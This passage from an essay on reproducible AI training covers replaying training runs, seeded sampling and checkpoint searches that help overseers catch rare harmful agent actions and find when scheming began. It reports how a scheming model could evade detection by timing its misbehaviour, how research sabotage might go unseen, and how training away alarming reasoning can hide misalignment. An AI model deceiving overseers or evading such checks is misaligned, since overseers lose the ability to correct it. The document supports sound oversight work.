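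This much variation is plausible, since Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit could alter about a tenth of a classifier's answers, and leaving out even a harmless example changes more than one bit. So the owner should also leave out a few unrelated examples, one at a time. If removing a note about delivery times also shifts the payment rate by 14 points, the first row is not evidence against x.

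Narrowing the interval to about 3 points either side would take about 25 seeds, or 50 training runs. If the update takes ten minutes, 50 runs would take a little over eight hours. Repeating all of OPEN-1B's training 50 times would take almost four years on the original 48 chips.

How the software removes the example also matters. Deleting it moves every later example up one place, which changes the batches that follow. Leaving its place empty keeps the other batches as they were, so the comparison is cleaner.

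Leaving out one example at a time can still miss the cause. If three corrections each teach the agent that regular customers don't need receipts, removing any one may change nothing, because the other two still teach it. The owner would have to remove all three together, so she must already suspect what they have in common.

### Removing a customer's data

An operator may also retrain without certain data for reasons other than testing, for example because a customer has asked the shop to delete her conversations. Removing the influence of data from a trained model is called machine unlearning, and Abdullah X designed his repeatable training for this purpose. As with the fraudster's false correction, the operator goes back to a checkpoint from before the data entered training and repeats the later updates without it.

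A model retrained without certain conversations retains as little trace of them with ordinary kernels as with deterministic ones. Deterministic replay also lets an outside party run the edited log from the same checkpoint and confirm that it produces the new weights.

The amount of retraining depends on how early in the run the first deleted example appears. If one request concerns an example at a random point, the operator has to repeat half the training on average. With k requests at random points, the average share is k/(k + 1), so handling nine requests together means repeating 90% of the run on average. For the furniture shop, a full year of weekly ten-minute updates would take less than nine hours to repeat. The developer of a large model would find it far harder to honour deletion requests this way.

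The record has to be complete here as well. The agent may have turned the conversation into a memory note, and a later training run may have used that note. Deleting only the original conversation would leave the customer's details in both. The links that EVOLUTION keeps between skills and the traces they came from would help the shop find such copies.

Replaying the log after deleting a customer's conversations gives the result of training on what remains. Even if the deletion is complete, this isn't the agent that would have existed if she had never written, because the later conversations in the log took place with an agent that had already learned from her. A small omission can also change unrelated answers, so the new agent has to pass the shop's tests again like any other update.

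### How a repeatable test can hide a rare action

Suppose that in one situation the agent has a 999 in 1,000 chance of refusing a doubtful refund and a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying it into a stranger's account. If the software always picks the most probable action, the agent will refuse every time, even if the test is repeated a million times. If the software instead samples actions according to their probabilities, 3,000 independent samples have a 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of including the payment at least once.

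A test that always picks the most probable word can misrepresent what the agent usually does. Suppose the agent's reply starts with "Approved" 40% of the time, "Sorry" 35% of the time and "Unfortunately" 25% of the time. The test would show an approval every time, although the agent refuses in 60% of sampled conversations.

If customers also get the version that always picks the most probable action, the first test is correct for that exact situation. But customers word their requests differently, and some wording might make the bad payment the most probable action.

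*Stochastic CHAOS* (January 2026) uses this kind of problem to argue against deterministic inference in general. It reports that looking only at the most probable answer hid both abilities and failures in tests of classification, controlled writing, reasoning and safety. Its main claim is that a model's competence lies in the whole distribution of possible answers, and that using deterministic inference means mistaking one path through that distribution for the model.

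Determinism doesn't limit an overseer to single-answer tests, which are rightly criticised. She can draw 3,000 seeds, run the agent once with each on batch-invariant kernels, and get 3,000 varied answers, all of which she can reproduce. If the payment appears with seed 1,742, she can run that seed again and study how the agent got there. If she sampled without recording the seeds, she might see the payment once and never again. *Stochastic CHAOS* itself asks for variability "in a controlled way", which recorded seeds can provide.

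The list of seeds should change over time. If a developer keeps adjusting the agent until all 3,000 runs show no problems, the result is only weak evidence of how the agent behaves on other seeds, so a final test needs new ones.

If the overseer knows exactly which harmful tool call she fears, she may be able to calculate its probability instead of drawing thousands of samples. She multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to each token in the call. For a call of three tokens with probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.1, the call's probability is 0.001. This is much faster than sampling for very rare actions, but it covers only the calls she has thought of. If the agent reasons before it acts, the probability also depends on that reasoning, which she would still have to sample.

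### Finding when a behaviour appeared

An overseer can also test earlier checkpoints to find out when an agent started to misbehave. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that this may be necessary to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. A finished model could evade detection if it chose carefully when to misbehave and its reasoning was too obscure to interpret. An earlier version might have been less careful or easier to understand.

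Apollo Research, which plans to carry out such assessments itself, thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain. It has not yet seen a case outside experiments.

OPEN-1B has about 810 saved checkpoints. If a behaviour appears once and stays, the overseer can find the first affected checkpoint in about ten tests, using the same halving search that locates the first mismatched hash. But if the behaviour appears and later disappears from view, as Apollo Research fears, the first and last checkpoints both appear unaffected. The overseer then can't rely on this search and has to test checkpoints throughout the run. For a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000, taking 3,000 samples from each checkpoint would require about 2.4 million samples.

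Monitoring during training takes fewer resources than replay and can give a first indication of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag such behaviour at different steps of reinforcement learning, and uses this to investigate causes and decide whether to continue training.

When two neighbouring checkpoints behave differently, Apollo Research suggests that the developer share only the training data used between them. In OPEN-1B, this would still be 100 steps with 1,152 windows of text each. With deterministic replay, the overseer can rebuild the unsaved states between the checkpoints and use about seven more tests to find the step at which the behaviour appeared. She can then repeat that step without some of its data.

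Tracing a behaviour to its source by replay works best when the cause is local, such as a faulty dataset that teaches the behaviour directly. But the behaviour might come from a weak pressure spread over hundreds of training environments. Removing any one of them would then change very little, and an overseer would learn little about the behaviour's origin from the step at which a test first detects it. Apollo Research expects developers to have an incentive to favour the local explanation, because a local cause is easier to fix.

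### Whether the overseer can judge what she finds

The owner of a furniture shop knows that refunding a table nobody returned is wrong. Judging a large developer's agents is harder, even with excellent records. METR's researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The researchers first thought that a word in the messages referred to a project phase, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They also don't know why many of the agents they were studying stopped at about the same time.

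Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, points out that passing a test is reassuring only if the test reliably detects misaligned models. Suppose safe agents always pass, and an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular agent is misaligned. If the test catches 90% of misaligned agents, a pass lowers that chance to about 1%. If it catches only 20%, the chance is still about 8%. Replaying the same run bit for bit doesn't improve either figure.

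The UK's AI Security Institute found no sabotage of research in tests of three Anthropic models, but warns that its method might not catch a sophisticated model that sabotages research only when it is confident of success.

Replay lets several overseers settle factual disputes about an agent's behaviour, though not disputes about how dangerous that behaviour is. They can all study the same agent in the same situation, and if one thinks a note caused a bad decision, the others can replay the decision without the note to check.

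Outsiders need access to do any of this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports the questions METR said an investigation should answer, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Investigators can't answer the first question from transcripts alone, because transcripts contain only what happened. To answer the second, they need access to the training history, which the August investigation did not cover.

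Apollo Research divides the access it wants into three levels:

| Access | What an assessor could learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate checkpoints | How the model's behaviour changed during training | Competitors could use large amounts of its reasoning to copy the model |
| Training data, environments and rewards | Whether real training rewarded the behaviour | Assessors would learn technical secrets that they can't forget |
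| The developer's decisions during training | How often the developer trained away warning signs | Nobody knows how much of this is too much |

To protect secrets, it suggests that assessors work on the developer's computers or start with an older model. None of the three levels requires bitwise reproducibility, but an assessor with the second level could use it to test suspected causes.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers alignment, but also proposes that developers work with METR to analyse their internal incidents, whether their agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up their research. Anthropic has gone further than most in granting access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the METR researchers have work laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those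 of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information from its reports but can't block publication.

### From a finding to a correction

A developer who finds a problem may remove the evidence of it instead of fixing it. Apollo Research gives the example of a developer who sees alarming thoughts in a model's reasoning and trains it on nicer ones. If the developer does this often enough, it becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to hide its thoughts. METR wants assessors to examine whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment.

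Replay can help test a correction. Suppose the owner adds a note forbidding the agent to refund that $900 table. When she restores the situation, the agent refuses the refund with every seed. She should also try a sofa, a different customer and a different excuse, because the note may have fixed only the case in the log. If the agent still refunds the sofa, she can go back to the original checkpoint and try removing the false rule instead.

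A developer can make the same mistake on a larger scale by training 30 corrected versions of a model and releasing the only one that its monitors don't flag. As with a hand-picked seed, replaying the released version won't reveal the selection. An auditor needs a record of which versions the developer rejected and why. Apollo Research hopes to get this from a review of the developer's decisions.
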